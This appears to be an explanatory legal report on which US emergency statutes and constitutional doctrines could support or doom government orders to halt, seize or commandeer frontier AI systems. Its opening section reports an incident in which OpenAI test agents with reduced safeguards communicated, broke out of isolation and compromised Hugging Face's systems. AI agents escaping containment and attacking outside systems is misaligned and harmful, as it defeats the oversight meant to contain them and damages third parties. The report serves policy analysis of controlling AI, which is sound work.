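# Which US emergency powers could survive a court challenge in a frontier AI crisis

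## What might the government order in an AI emergency, and what law could it cite?

Emergency powers let a US president act in a crisis without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. Congress has granted most of them in advance, in statutes on war production, foreign threats, communications and electricity. Presidents have claimed a few more directly from the Constitution. Congress wrote none of these statutes with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. To stop an AI system that was doing serious damage, or seemed about to, a president would have to issue an order under a law meant for factories, radio stations or foreign bank accounts. The company that received the order could ask a federal court to strike it down.

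No better-fitting law is available yet. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed AI rules in several countries and found that Congress had enacted no federal regime for halting an AI system. State AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but they give no official the power to interrupt a running system.

### The technology and who controls it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the American companies that build them. A model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

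Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell API access, which lets customers use the model over the internet without holding a copy. A developer can cut off API access for everyone at short notice. Some developers publish their weights instead, and nobody can recall them afterward. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis argued in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that once weights reach the public or a malicious group, preventing their use becomes very hard.

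Developers make a model in a training run, which takes weeks or months. Training a model and running it afterward both need compute, meaning chips and the data centers that house them. Control of compute is often split between companies. Google owns much of the compute it uses, while Anthropic rents from cloud providers such as Amazon, and a cloud provider may lease the building or the chips from somebody else.

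The split matters because every government order must be directed at a particular company. The developer holds the weights and runs the API. The cloud provider can stop the model by switching off the machines it runs on, even if the developer objects, though the provider may know little about what its customer is computing. Barnett and colleagues see compute as the main place governments could intervene, by limiting who gets advanced chips, monitoring their use or shutting them off.

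### Six orders

Most people picture an order to switch off a model already in use. An incident in July 2026 suggests what might trigger one. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with reduced safeguards, on about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that pursue a task over many steps on their own). It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. By Perez's account, they found a way to communicate, broke out, and some 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. If a model with millions of users behaved like that, officials would want it switched off within hours. The nearest precedent is the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers.

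An order to halt a training run would rest on a forecast of harm, since an unfinished model has usually harmed nobody. If tests midway through a run showed that the model could already do most of its developers' research, and officials doubted that the company could contain the finished version, the government would have to act before the run ended. Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a finished model), because once a dangerous system exists, stopping further training does little and the authorities have to restrict the machines that run it.

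In other emergencies, the government would want computing power for its own use. If AI-assisted attacks were hitting hospitals and banks, federal agencies might need thousands of chips at once to find and patch the software flaws the attackers were exploiting. An order to hand over compute would go to a cloud provider, which would have to displace paying customers.

Officials might also demand access to a model, either through an API or by obtaining its weights. API access can leave the company's safeguards and monitoring in place. With the weights, the government can run the model on its own computers and change it as it likes. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, American agencies could demand their own copy to learn what the thief can now do.

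A company's refusal could also prompt a government order, and something close to this has already happened. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how Anthropic insisted in February 2026 that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute soon drew attention to the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute, which the Associated Press explained in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

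The government might order a system's network connection or electricity cut when the developer cannot stop the system itself. For example, a stolen copy of a model might be running on rented servers in several states, under accounts that lead to a shell company, and the developer could not shut it down. The order would have to go to internet carriers, data-center operators or electric utilities that had done nothing wrong, and their other customers might lose service too. The order might also fail, because Perez warns that stopping AI agents at one point can leave their activity running elsewhere.

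The last order is to seize a laboratory. Federal officials would take over a developer's offices, computer systems and model weights, and either run them or freeze them. A president might try this if the company's leaders openly defied an earlier order, or if investigators concluded that people working for a foreign intelligence service inside the company controlled the weights. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

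### What an emergency declaration does, and what it means to survive

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring a national emergency lets the president use powers that Congress has granted in other statutes. The declaration creates no power by itself. Well over a hundred of these statutory powers exist, and the president must name the ones he intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

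So government lawyers would still have to find a statute that fits. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey by the legal research institute LawAI, covers most of the candidates. An emergency declaration matters for only some of them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president control transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, which covers radio and wire networks, also requires a presidential finding, though this can be a proclamation of war or public peril.

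The president can use the Defense Production Act (DPA) without declaring an emergency. The act lets the president issue rated orders, which a company must perform ahead of its other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. These actions must promote "national defense", a term whose definition Congress has repeatedly widened. Official guidance that LawAI cites extends these powers to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters.

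Export controls are ordinary regulations that apply all the time. A company needs a license to send certain goods, software or data to foreigners, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The Federal Power Act has its own emergency findings for electricity, separate from the National Emergencies Act.

LawAI's short answer was that these laws could not together support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. That answer does not settle the emergency cases, because a single order against one model or one data center requires much less statutory authority than a permanent licensing system. LawAI also declined to estimate how any use of these laws would fare in court, because the result would depend too heavily on how officials carried it out. That reason is fair, since the same statute might support an order to reserve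 a tenth of a data center for a month but not an order to close it.

An order survives a challenge if the courts rule, with no appeal left, that the law allowed it. Before then, a judge can suspend the order within days of a lawsuit, and an appeals court can lift the suspension just as quickly. These interim rulings don't settle whether the order survives, and they depend partly on who would suffer more from waiting.

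An order that courts eventually reject can therefore stay in force for a long time. The tariffs that President Trump imposed under IEEPA in 2025 remained in force for months after a trial court first ruled against them, until the Supreme Court struck them down in 2026. An AI order might need far less time to achieve its purpose, so in a real emergency, officials could get everything they wanted from an unlawful shutdown before they lost the case. Anthropic had its withdrawn models back in general use by July 1, less than three weeks after the June order, which is too soon for a lawsuit to reach a final ruling.

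### Where federal policy stands

The Trump administration has so far relied mostly on cooperation. On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). O'Brien reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) that the president had called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier version and feared it would slow American companies down.

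Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review misses whatever a major developer chooses not to submit. The public cannot easily judge the arrangement because the White House refused to publish the finished framework, as Fortune reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September, the White House was still facing calls to release it, including ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

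Section 3(c) of the executive order says that nothing in the vetting section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lawyers for a company facing an emergency order would surely quote that line, but it would help little because it covers only the vetting section. Elsewhere in the executive order, the president left intact every power that agencies already hold by law and added that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court. The Commerce Department issued a directive against Anthropic ten days after the executive order. As Perez observes, the executive order supplied no legal basis for that directive, and it does not settle who may order a halt.

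On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of its board, but the accord gave the government no power to stop anything. The signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

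In early December the companies agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by December 31, and minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law.

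Trump has said that no new law is needed. In mid-September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more government oversight, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Boak reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He also claimed that the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws already give the government enough power to rein in AI threats. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, paired this claim with experts' warning that nobody has tested these tools against frontier models, and noted that the Act was due to expire in December.

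### The orders and the laws

Each order below is paired with the law that government lawyers could plausibly cite for it. Several of these pairings are weak, and for a seizure the lawyers may have only the Constitution to cite.

| Order | Who would receive it | Laws the government might cite |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a deployed model | Developer | Export controls; IEEPA; DPA allocation power |
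| Halt a training run | Developer or cloud provider | DPA allocation power; DPA rated orders that displace the run; IEEPA, if foreign interests are involved |
| Provide compute | Cloud provider or chip owner | DPA rated orders and allocation power |
| Provide model access or weights | Developer | DPA rated orders and allocation power |
| Cut network or power | Internet carrier, data-center operator or utility | Communications Act, section 606; Federal Power Act |
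| Seize a laboratory | Developer | No statute that plainly fits; the president's own constitutional powers |

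## How do courts decide whether a president has exceeded his power?

A president can give a private company an order only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives him the power. If the company sues, judges decide whether either source authorizes the order, not whether the order was wise. An order to switch off a dangerous AI model could therefore be unlawful even if it was urgent and popular.

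### The steel seizure case

Courts use a method that came out of a labor dispute. In April 1952 the United States was at war in Korea, and its steelworkers were about to strike after months of failed wage talks. President Truman feared that a stoppage would leave troops short of weapons. Hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He told Congress about the seizure the next morning, and Congress took no action.

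The companies obeyed under protest and sued. They argued that Truman had made law, which only Congress may do. The government replied that he had acted to prevent a national catastrophe. Its lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told the trial judge, David Pine, that the seizure rested on the president's inherent powers and not on any statute, according to Milestone Documents' reference entry *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Pine ruled against the seizure. Less than two months after Truman's order, the Supreme Court agreed with Pine, six to three, in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952).

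While drafting the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a law on labor disputes, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in an emergency. The act instead let the government seek a court order delaying a strike for 80 days, which Truman did not do. Two other statutes, including the DPA as it then stood, let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them.

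Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that Truman's power had to come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that no statute authorized the seizure. His role as commander in chief did not let him take private property at home to stop a labor dispute from halting production. Nor could he rely on his duty to carry out the laws, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make them.

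The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and only William O. Douglas was as strict as Black. Tom Clark thought that a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for it, but here Congress had set several. The six justices who voted against the seizure therefore did not all reject emergency power. The dissenters, led by Chief Justice Fred Vinson, thought the military and economic danger justified Truman's actions.

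### Justice Jackson's three tiers

Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them.

In tier one, Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president can then use all of his own power plus any power Congress can delegate. Judges presume the action is lawful, and a challenger usually wins only by showing that the federal government as a whole lacks the power to take it, for instance because a constitutional right forbids it.

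In tier two, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it, so the president has to rely on his own constitutional authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" because the president and Congress may share power there, or it may be unclear which of them has it. He offered no firm test and expected the outcome to depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory.

In tier three, the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and his power is "at its lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any power that Congress has over the same subject. A court can uphold his action only if it finds that the Constitution gives power over the subject to the president alone.

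Jackson put the steel seizure in tier three. Congress had passed three laws that dealt with seizures or strikes in other ways, and he thought Truman's order was inconsistent with all of them, even though Congress had never passed a law against seizing steel mills. Felix Frankfurter, another justice in the majority, put more weight on the amendment Congress rejected in 1947.

That reasoning could matter for the AI bills now before Congress. If Congress voted down a power to shut models off, a company could argue that a later shutdown order belonged in tier three. A bill that died in committee would be much weaker evidence that Congress opposed the power, since bills die for many reasons.

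### Related laws and long practice

A president can sometimes win in court even if no statute exactly covers what he did. In 1979, after militants in Tehran took American embassy staff hostage, President Carter used IEEPA to freeze Iranian government property in the United States. American companies sued Iran for money they said it owed them, and some won court orders reserving part of the frozen property for their claims. One was Dames & Moore, an engineering firm seeking about $3.4 million for work on a nuclear power project. In January 1981 Iran agreed to free the hostages, and the United States agreed to end the lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. Carter canceled the companies' hold on the property and ordered its transfer. President Reagan then suspended the lawsuits.

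In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld both presidents' orders, on different grounds. IEEPA lets the president nullify rights in foreign property and direct its transfer, so Carter's orders belonged in tier one. Reagan's order was harder to defend, because neither IEEPA nor an 1868 law on Americans held abroad authorized him to suspend a lawsuit.

The justices upheld it anyway. They read IEEPA as a sign that Congress accepted broad presidential action in such a crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). They also relied on the fact that presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since the eighteenth century. Congress had gone along with this, which lawyers call acquiescence, and had even passed laws to help distribute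 the money.

An AI shutdown order would have no such history behind it. Presidents have no decades-long practice, known to Congress, of ordering companies to shut off their software, and one directive to Anthropic in June 2026 does not establish one. The Supreme Court also warned repeatedly in 1981 that its ruling was narrow.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) confirmed limits on a president's power to act without authorization from Congress. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The police had never told him he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush then directed state courts to comply.

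The Supreme Court held that Bush could not do this. The Senate had approved the relevant treaties on the understanding that they would not bind American courts until Congress passed a statute. A president who made them binding by himself was therefore acting against Congress's implied will, which put him in tier three. Bush's lawyers cited the practice that had helped Reagan's order survive, in which presidents settled claims with foreign governments. The Court found that practice too different to support Bush's directive, and found that no president had ever before sent such a directive to state courts.

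Presidents rarely win in tier three, but one did in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had passed a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to follow it because the United States then took no position on which country had sovereignty over the city. The Court sided with the department, holding that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign governments and their territory, so Congress could not make him contradict his own position in a passport.

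Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before let a president defy an act of Congress in foreign affairs. To win in tier three, a president defending an AI order would need a power as exclusive as that of recognizing foreign governments, which is very different from telling an American company what to run on its computers.

### Why most cases turn on a statute

Truman acted without relying on a statute, but government lawyers now almost always cite one, and the judge's reading of it usually decides which tier the order falls in. If the statute covers the order, the order falls in tier one and will probably stand. If it doesn't, the order may fall in tier three, because a statute that grants a limited power on strict conditions suggests that Congress did not want the president to take more. Tier two mostly covers subjects on which Congress has not legislated.

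In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government conceded that a president has no peacetime power of his own to impose tariffs. As Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted, it defended the tariffs only as a tier-one action, so it had no other legal argument once a majority held that the statute did not authorize them.

The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds the power a statute gives him does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Congress had created a commission to recommend military bases for closure, and the president could accept or reject its list only as a whole. President George H. W. Bush accepted a list that included the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and others sued, arguing that officials had broken the statute's procedures. An appeals court had reasoned that if they were right,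 Bush had exceeded his statutory power and therefore violated the constitutional separation of powers.

The justices rejected the argument that every statutory mistake is also a constitutional violation, because that would erase the difference between the two. They distinguished the steel case because Truman had claimed no statutory authority in it, so the only dispute was over his power under the Constitution.

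*Dalton* limits how a company can challenge an AI order in court. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but the president does not count as an agency under that law. A company cannot avoid this limit merely by calling a statutory error unconstitutional. And where Congress has left a choice to the president's discretion, as it did with the base closures, judges will not review how he made it. The company would usually do better to sue the officials who carry out the order and argue that the statute did not authorize the order at all.

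### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared two national emergencies, one over drug trafficking and one over trade deficits, and responded to both with tariffs under IEEPA. He set tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

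IEEPA requires a declared emergency and an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" many kinds of dealings in property with a foreign interest, including its importation. The government argued that a tariff is one way to regulate imports. Its case rested on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute.

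Writing for the majority, Roberts observed that IEEPA contains a long list of powers but never mentions tariffs or duties. When Congress wants presidents to impose tariffs, he noted, it names them and usually adds caps, time limits or required investigations. "Regulate" is a broad word, but it does not ordinarily include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate securities trading, but nobody thinks it can tax that trading. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

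The words around "regulate" also counted against the government's reading. The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so that reading would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional. None of the other verbs concerns raising money. In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan counted 99 combinations of IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealings, and noted that the 98 other than regulating imports raise no revenue.

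The majority did not say how far the power to regulate imports otherwise goes. Its reasoning was mostly about taxes, which an AI shutdown order would not involve. It also did not decide whether IEEPA could apply to an American company's model.

### Major questions

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires officials who claim a power of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly authorized it. Broad wording that could be read to include the power is not enough.

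Roberts gave several reasons for applying the major questions doctrine. Taxation is a core power of Congress, and no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years. The government itself had also emphasized the stakes, citing projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and that trade deals reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion.

Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the major questions doctrine unnecessary because the government lost even on an ordinary reading of IEEPA. Ketanji Brown Jackson added that judges should consult the congressional committee reports from IEEPA's drafting. Those reports described the clause as a power to control or freeze foreign property, and she concluded that Congress had not meant it to cover tariffs. Because of this split, Roberts's passages on major questions expressed the views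 of only three justices. The Congressional Research Service notes that they are not binding precedent.

Gorsuch and Barrett accepted the doctrine but disagreed about what it is. Barrett sees it as ordinary reading in context. In an earlier case, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, most people would say she went beyond her instructions, even though the children had fun.

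Gorsuch answered that common sense about the word "fun" cannot explain this. He argued that the babysitter is using somebody else's authority, and that anyone in that position needs clear permission before doing something extraordinary. He traced the rule back through old English and American cases on corporations and agents. In his view, the rule protects Congress, because once judges have found a power in a vague statute, it is very hard for Congress to take back, since the president can veto the bill.

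The disagreement between Barrett and Gorsuch matters for AI because no emergency statute mentions AI models. Barrett wrote that she would accept less obvious clues that Congress meant to grant a major power, while she understood Gorsuch to require Congress to speak precisely. Gorsuch denied that he was asking for magic words. Still, a government lawyer defending an AI order under general statutory language would have a better chance of persuading Barrett than Gorsuch.

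### The dissents and foreign affairs

Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined. He thought IEEPA's words plainly covered tariffs. President Nixon had put a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under a phrase in an earlier statute. Congress reused that phrase in IEEPA two years after the ruling. Kavanaugh also found it odd that, under the majority's reading, a president could ban every import from China in an emergency but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them.

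One account of the major questions doctrine lists four things judges look for: whether officials have discovered a new power in an old statute, how earlier officials read that statute, whether the action lies within the officials' usual field, and whether the statute's wording is indirect. Gorsuch accepted the list and thought three of the four counted against the tariffs, while Kavanaugh thought all four supported them.

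Any AI order would be at a disadvantage on the first of these, because most of the statutes a president might cite date from 1934 to 1977, and he would be applying them to a technology that Congress had not imagined.

Kavanaugh's second argument matters more for AI. He wrote that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs and should not start now, because Congress usually writes foreign affairs statutes broadly to give presidents room to act. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the justices allowed the military to hold an American who had fought for the Taliban, although the law authorizing force after September 11 did not mention detention. He also cited *Dames & Moore*, in which the Court upheld Reagan's order while admitting that no statute specifically authorized it.

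Roberts replied that an exception for foreign affairs made little sense for tariffs, since the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. Gorsuch was willing to relax the doctrine where the president and Congress have overlapping constitutional powers, as they do over the armed forces, and he thought this overlap explained both of Kavanaugh's examples. But he objected to exempting every action with a foreign purpose, and asked whether a rule to limit climate change, a global problem, would then be exempt too.

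By Kavanaugh's count, six of the nine justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept it at all. But the dissenters strongly support the doctrine in domestic cases, so as many as six of the nine might apply it to an order they regarded as domestic.

Both sides could argue about which kind of case an AI order is. Kavanaugh wrote of national security as well as foreign policy, and the government would surely describe a dangerous model as a security threat. But he also stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. An order halting an American company's training run in Texas, on the company's own chips, looks domestic unless the danger involves foreign theft or foreign customers.

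Thomas added a theory that no other justice joined. He believes that Congress may delegate its power over foreign trade to the president as freely as it likes, but may not delegate, even in clear words, the power to make rules that take away people's life, liberty or property. He put much regulation of domestic commerce in that second category. His theory favored the tariffs, but it could count against an order that stopped a company from using its own computers in the United States, even if Congress had passed a statute authorizing such orders.

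### Does an emergency change the rules?

The government argued in the tariff case that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them to deal with the unforeseen. Roberts rejected this argument, writing that "there is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". He quoted Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and pointed out that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, declared over the hostage crisis in Iran.

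Kavanaugh quoted the same 1952 opinion for the opposite purpose, citing a footnote in which Jackson accepted that Congress can delegate power more loosely in foreign affairs than at home. Kavanaugh added that Congress narrowed presidents' emergency powers in the 1970s but still kept the broad wording in IEEPA, because crises are hard to foresee. He also thought Roberts had exaggerated the danger of an unchecked president, since Congress can refuse to fund what it dislikes.

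Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts's passage on emergencies. But a majority of the Court had rejected almost the same argument in 2023, in a case that grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic.

In the first of these cases, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had barred landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants, citing a 1944 law that allowed regulations needed to prevent the spread of disease. Officials had used the law for measures such as quarantine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court found that it did not authorize housing policy worth nearly $50 billion. In 2022 the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that required vaccination or testing for 84 million workers. The agency had relied on its power to ensure safe workplaces, but in half a century it had never used that power for a general public-health measure.

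The 2023 case, *Biden v. Nebraska*, involved the statute most like the emergency powers a president might use for AI. Congress had let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student-loan rules during a national emergency, and the secretary relied on those words in a plan to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The government argued that the law was meant to give him flexibility in a crisis. The Court held that he had rewritten the loan program, which Congress had not authorized.

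The government won one pandemic case, *Biden v. Missouri*, on the same day in 2022 that it lost the workplace case. The justices upheld a vaccination rule for millions of health-care workers, although the statute referred only to health and safety at their facilities, not to vaccines. Officials had long set broadly similar conditions for hospitals. A large order under a broadly worded statute can therefore survive if it resembles what the same officials normally do. Lawyers defending an order to reserve chips for defense work would want to argue that this case governs.

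An order against a single company could raise a major question even if it involved far less than the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Court's examples, because judges also consider what else the government's reading of a statute would allow. In the tariff case, Roberts objected that the government's reading would have let the president tax any product from any country, at any rate, for as long as he liked. A company could likewise argue that if an old statute lets the president switch off one model, it lets him switch off every model, and perhaps any software he calls a threat. The government would have a better answer if the order named a specific danger and ended on a fixed date.

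None of these cases involved a danger that unfolded within hours. The tariffs were a response to decades of trade deficits, and the pandemic rules were issued long after the virus arrived. Judges might read a doubtful statute more generously if an AI model were attacking hospitals than in a case about student debt, but the written doctrine gives them little reason to. Gorsuch cited an 1841 English case, which held that a mine's manager could not borrow on the owners' credit without their express permission, even in a sudden emergency.

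### A test for emergency orders

Judges have asked much the same questions in all of these cases, and together those questions make a usable test, though no court has adopted a single checklist.

1. Does the text cover the order? Judges begin with the statute's verbs and what they apply to, then look at how Congress has granted the same power elsewhere. A power to ban something does not automatically include every milder measure, as the tariff case established.

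2. Has the president met the statute's conditions? He may need to declare an emergency, make a formal finding, identify a foreign threat or follow a procedure. Truman could not use the seizure statutes of 1952 because he had not met theirs.

3. Does past practice support the order? Long use that Congress knew about and accepted can help fill a gap in the text, as in *Dames & Moore*. If nobody has found the power in an old statute for decades, judges will doubt that it is there.

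4. How large is the claimed power? The measure is everything that the same reading would allow, including orders the president has not yet given. If that is vast, and the order counts as domestic, general words will probably not be enough.

5. Which tier results? An order that the text covers, with its conditions met, belongs in tier one. If Congress has been silent, the order belongs in tier two, and the president needs some constitutional power of his own. If Congress has refused the power or prescribed another method, the order belongs in tier three, and he needs a power that Congress cannot touch.

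6. Does a constitutional right block the order? Congress cannot authorize a president to violate one, so a company can win on this ground even in tier one.

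## Can the Defense Production Act force a company to provide compute or model access?

Of the laws a president might cite in an AI emergency, the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the government the clearest power to tell a company what to supply and to whom. Congress wrote it so that weapons makers could get steel, copper and parts ahead of civilian buyers. A company that sells cloud computing or access to an AI model would have little hope of arguing that the act does not apply to it at all, but a better chance of arguing that the act does not cover the particular thing the government wants.

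### The text of Title I

The relevant powers are in 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), under the heading *Priority in contracts and orders*.

The Defense Production Act's priority power lets the president require a company to perform any contract he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of its other work. If a chipmaker owes chips to both the Air Force and a retailer and cannot deliver to both on time, the president can require it to supply the Air Force first.

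A company could otherwise escape that rule by declining the Air Force's order, so Congress also let the president require "any person he finds to be capable" of the work to accept the contract. This power exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and a company could argue that Congress therefore meant only to give the government priority over other customers, not to make companies build new things. The government would answer that a company can be "capable" of making something it has never sold. Congress excluded contracts of employment, so the president cannot use this power to make an engineer stay in her job.

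The last part of the sentence lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate. To allocate ordinarily means to divide a supply among its users. During the Korean War, officials used the power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Congress added the word "services" in 1991, which helps the government because cloud computing and API access are services.

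The next subsection bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs any other way without serious disruption to civilian buyers. This finding is easy to make on paper. In March 2020 President Trump made it for masks, ventilators and other medical supplies in one sentence of an executive order. The subsection mentions only materials, so the limit would plainly cover chips but perhaps not rented computing time.

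Congress gave the president broad discretion by using words like "deems", and under *Dalton v. Specter* judges will not review how he uses it. Judges would still decide for themselves what "allocate", "services" and "capable" mean, and most lawsuits over an AI order would be about those words.

### Definitions and regulations

The DPA's definition of "national defense" covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, aid to foreign militaries, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complained that the definition keeps expanding and that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize industries they favor. The definition would easily cover an order to help defend hospitals and banks against AI-assisted attacks.

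Under the Act, "services" include any effort needed to develop, produce, deliver or use an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", as well as other national defense activities. The president can designate a technology as critical. "Facilities" include buildings and the services that go with them, which would cover a data center. "Materials" include products, components and technical information ancillary to their use.

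The Commerce Department's regulations implement these powers. A contract under the priority power is rated either DO or DX. According to NDIA, a defense industry association, DO orders go ahead of unrated ones where delivery dates require it, and DX orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon rates the vast majority of its contracts DO and reserves DX for a few programs.

A company must normally accept a rated order, but 15 C.F.R. 700.13 lists exceptions. It must reject an order it cannot fill by the requested date and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. Companies usually have several working days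 to answer, but in an emergency an order can require an answer within six hours of receipt.

The Commerce Department can override a company's grounds for refusing a rated order. President Obama's Executive Order 13603 (2012), which still divides DPA powers among agencies, assigns most industrial products and services to the Secretary of Commerce. The Pentagon places rated orders with Commerce's permission, but a defense secretary would need Commerce to override a valid refusal or to allocate computing services.

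Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order can go to prison for up to a year. The act sets a maximum fine of $10,000, which general sentencing law raises to $200,000 for a company. A frontier developer could easily pay either fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance, and a company that disobeyed that order would be in contempt of court.

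Under section 4557 of the act, no one is liable for damages that result from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the leading case, Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering about 90 jets late during the Vietnam War. The manufacturer had put military work first, often after informal requests from officials. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the airline's $24.5 million verdict and held that even informal requests could excuse the delays. A cloud provider that cut off paying customers to make room for the government would have a strong defense if those customers sued.

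Section 4557 gives companies a defense against lawsuits, but it does not require the government to cover their losses. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA contracts paid to settle claims by sick veterans, then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court read the section as only a defense and rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

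### First place in the queue

Suppose a wave of AI-assisted attacks begins and federal agencies want thousands of API accounts at once to search for software flaws. The developer is already turning customers away because it lacks compute. The government sends a rated order for the same service the developer sells to everyone else, at the usual price and terms.

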